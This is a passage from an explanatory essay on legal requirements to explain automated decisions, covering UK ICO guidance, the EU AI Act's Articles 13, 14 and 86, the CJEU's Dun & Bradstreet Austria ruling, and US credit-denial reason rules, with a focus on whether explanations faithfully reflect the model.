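The ICO also writes that the primary aim of explaining a decision is "justifying a particular result" to the person affected. This wording is risky. If the bank's model refused her for a bad reason, a faithful explanation would reveal that reason, but a bank trying to justify the refusal might choose a more flattering explanation. The ICO does ask organisations whether their explanation tools give "meaningful and accurate information" about a complex system's logic, but it leaves them to work out how to show this.

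The guidance is not law, and the law it is based on has changed. According to the ICO, all the data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 are now in force. The Act permits fully automated decisions in more circumstances than before, but organisations must still inform people about significant decisions made this way, hear their objections, provide human intervention and let them contest the result. Organisations need to read the older guidance alongside these provisions.

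### Instructions and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. Under Article 13, the *provider* of a high-risk system (usually its developer) must make the system transparent enough for the *deployer* (the organisation using it) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.

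Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Under Article 86, a person can ask a deployer to explain a decision made using certain high-risk systems if the decision significantly affects her and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role in the decision-making and the main elements of the decision, even if an employee made the final choice.

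| | Article 13 | Article 14 | Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information or explanation | The deployer | The people overseeing the system | The person affected |
| When it is needed | Before and during use | During use | After a decision |
| Main purpose | Appropriate use | Control | Grounds for contesting |

The right in Article 86 covers systems that Annex III of the Act lists by use, such as those for assessing creditworthiness or job applicants, but excludes critical infrastructure. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Medical devices are usually high-risk under a different part of the Act, so a patient could not normally use Article 86 to ask why a weaning model had predicted "ready", though her clinician would benefit from Articles 13 and 14.

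The Act does not require every high-risk system to generate an explanation with each output. The instructions must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information that explains its output. A provider could therefore argue that clear instructions, tested error rates and a confidence score let a deployer interpret the output well enough. This flexibility seems sensible, because the evidence that highlighted images help clinicians is weak.

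The Act also leaves a lot undecided. CERRE's *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High Risk AI Systems* (2025), a think-tank paper, points out that general criteria are hard to derive because the Act covers so many techniques and uses, and recommends defining the main categories of information that providers must supply. Article 15 requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, but none of these articles sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

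These requirements apply to aircraft systems indirectly, through aviation rules that must take the requirements into account. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* maps EASA's ethical objectives to several articles of the Act, including 13 and 14. The slides also show EASA moving overreliance into its human-factors guidance, where it sets objectives for operational explanations.

In 2026, an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems listed by use, and 2 August 2028 for safety components of products covered by other EU legislation. Articles 13 and 14 apply from these dates.

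It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The original date was 2 August 2026, and the article is not in the chapter on high-risk systems that the Omnibus postponed. But it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the classification rules are in the postponed chapter. Until December 2027, someone contesting an automated refusal would probably do better to rely on data protection law.

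### A refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit inadequate. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment, and the company objected that this would reveal a trade secret.

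An Austrian federal court found that the company had broken the GDPR by failing to provide the information or adequately justify withholding it. When CK tried to have that ruling enforced, the Vienna city authorities declined because they thought the company had already disclosed enough. She challenged that decision in a Vienna court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice. The Vienna court had also noticed that the information CK received suggested her creditworthiness was particularly good, although she had been refused because of the assessment.

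The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to obtain the result. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough.

The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court left the national court to decide what CK needed.

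In 2017, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that the GDPR entitles people to information about a system's general functionality but not to an explanation of a specific decision. That view is now hard to defend for automated decisions of this kind, because CK could not learn what the company had done with her data from an account of how credit scoring usually works.

The Court linked the right to information with the right to contest an automated decision. An applicant who doesn't know how a company used her data can hardly argue that the company made a mistake. The judgment therefore mainly concerns the grounds for contesting a decision, although an explanation in one case may expose a fault that affects many other cases.

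The words "actually applied" also require a form of faithfulness. A plausible account of how lenders usually assess customers would not satisfy them if the model had done something else. The Court did not set a technical test, but an expert can check a counterfactual. Suppose the company said that CK would have passed with two years at her address instead of one. The expert could change that entry and run the model again. If CK then passed, that would confirm the statement, but it would not show that the address was the only important factor.

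If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or protected data about other people, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court. That body then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. National law cannot replace this case-by-case decision with a general rule that excludes trade secrets from disclosure.

An applicant with one short explanation can't tell whether it is faithful, but a court that sees the disputed material can appoint an expert to compare the explanation with it. Checking the explanation may still be difficult if the company hands over only documents, because testing a counterfactual requires a working copy of the model or someone willing to run it.

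The judgment applies throughout the EU, but only to decisions that meet the GDPR's definition of automated decision-making. Under an earlier judgment about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that broad definition can include producing a credit score if another company draws heavily on the score to decide whether to offer a contract. UK courts can take both rulings into account but do not have to follow them.

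### Specific reasons in US credit law

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must either give her the specific reasons or tell her that she can request them, whether or not a computer made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, generally require the lender to notify her within 30 days of receiving a completed application.

The lender must give its principal reasons and may not simply say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low. The official commentary on the regulation advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how the whole model works, or how a factor named in the notice, such as "length of residence", counted against the applicant.

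The commentary also describes ways to choose the reasons when a lender uses a points-based score. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark. Another compares them with the average among all applicants. The following invented figures show that the choice can matter:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Average for all applicants |
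|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 50 | 45 |
| Income | 20 | 35 | 42 |
| Length of employment | 15 | 22 | 25 |

Her largest shortfall is 20 points for payment history when she is compared with people near the pass mark, but 22 points for income when she is compared with all applicants. A lender that gave only one reason could name either, depending on which method it used. SHAP scores also depend on the reference group, so lenders using complex models still have to choose one, as they did with simple scorecards.

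Of the rules and guidance above, the US commentary most explicitly requires faithfulness. The stated reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness, and the commentary gives the age of a car as an example. The lender can't replace an odd reason with a more sensible one, so it must explain its decision rather than justify it.

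For a points-based score, anyone with the scorecard can check the reasons by subtraction. Checking them is harder for a neural network, because the lender has to estimate which factors mattered using a method such as SHAP, and different methods can give different answers. The regulation doesn't say how lenders should resolve these differences.

The notice gives the applicant grounds for contesting a refusal and can help her detect discrimination. If the lender used a credit report, a separate law also entitles her to a free copy, so she can check it for mistakes. But the notice gives her little reason to trust the model, because two lenders could truthfully give her the same reasons even if one lender's model predicted defaults accurately and the other's barely did better than chance.

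In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a circular stating that lenders must give specific reasons for denying credit, even when they use complex algorithms. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on the circular. Lenders using complex models therefore still need evidence that their stated reasons are the real ones. They could get some by improving each listed factor in a refused application and checking whether the model's output improves.
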